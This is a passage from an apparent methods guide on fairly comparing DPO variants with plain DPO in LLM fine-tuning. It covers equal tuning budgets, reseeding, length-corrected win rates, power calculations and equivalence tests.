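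3. Choose the settings on held-out prompts, as *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* did, and not on the final benchmark. Validation loss is a poor substitute. For the smallest model that Mahadik and colleagues tested, it selected the worst settings for chat.
4. Match the total computation. If the variant samples five answers per prompt, plain DPO should get the same budget for more pairs, more epochs or its own sampled answers. Results at equal numbers of training steps are worth reporting as well.
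5. Train both methods again with new seeds after tuning, and check that different seeds produce different models.
6. Report length-corrected win rates and average answer lengths, use at least two judges, and include the SFT model as a baseline. Keep the generated answers so that a later judge can score them.
7. Test tasks outside the training data, including some that require generated answers in a fixed format. Score these both strictly and flexibly.

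Equal tuning matters even when the settings make no difference. Suppose all settings are equally good and scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point. The best of 24 runs will score about 1.95 points above the true average, and the best of six about 1.27 points. A variant with 24 tuning runs would seem to beat a baseline with six by 0.7 points through luck. The new seeds in the fifth step remove this advantage.

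Short runs can reduce the compute needed for tuning. Mahadik and colleagues found that rankings after about 30% of training had a correlation of 0.63 to 0.90 with the final rankings. One could stop 24 runs at that point, finish the best four, and retrain the winner with five new seeds. This takes the equivalent of 15 full runs per method, compared with 29 if every tuning run were finished. The short runs should follow the learning-rate schedule of a full run, because the study's early results came from runs on that schedule.

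The number of final seeds needed depends on how much the results vary. If the standard deviation is 2.27 points, as in Li's main comparison, each method needs about 20 runs for an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference, and about 80 runs for a one-point difference. DPO's three corrected runs had a standard deviation of only about 0.75 points, and with that much variation four runs per method would be enough to detect a two-point difference. A few trial runs of plain DPO give a first estimate of the variation. These run counts are for a single planned comparison, and testing many variants at once requires more runs.

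A claim that a variant does no harm needs a different test, because a non-significant difference may only mean that there were too few runs. In an equivalence test, researchers decide in advance how large a difference would matter, then check whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within that limit. In Li's results, the hinge loss differed from DPO by 0.11 points, with a p-value of 0.94. But the 90% interval runs from about −2.7 to +2.9 points, so we cannot conclude that the two losses are equivalent to within two points. If the only concern is harm, only the lower end of the interval matters, and it still allows a drop of more than two points.
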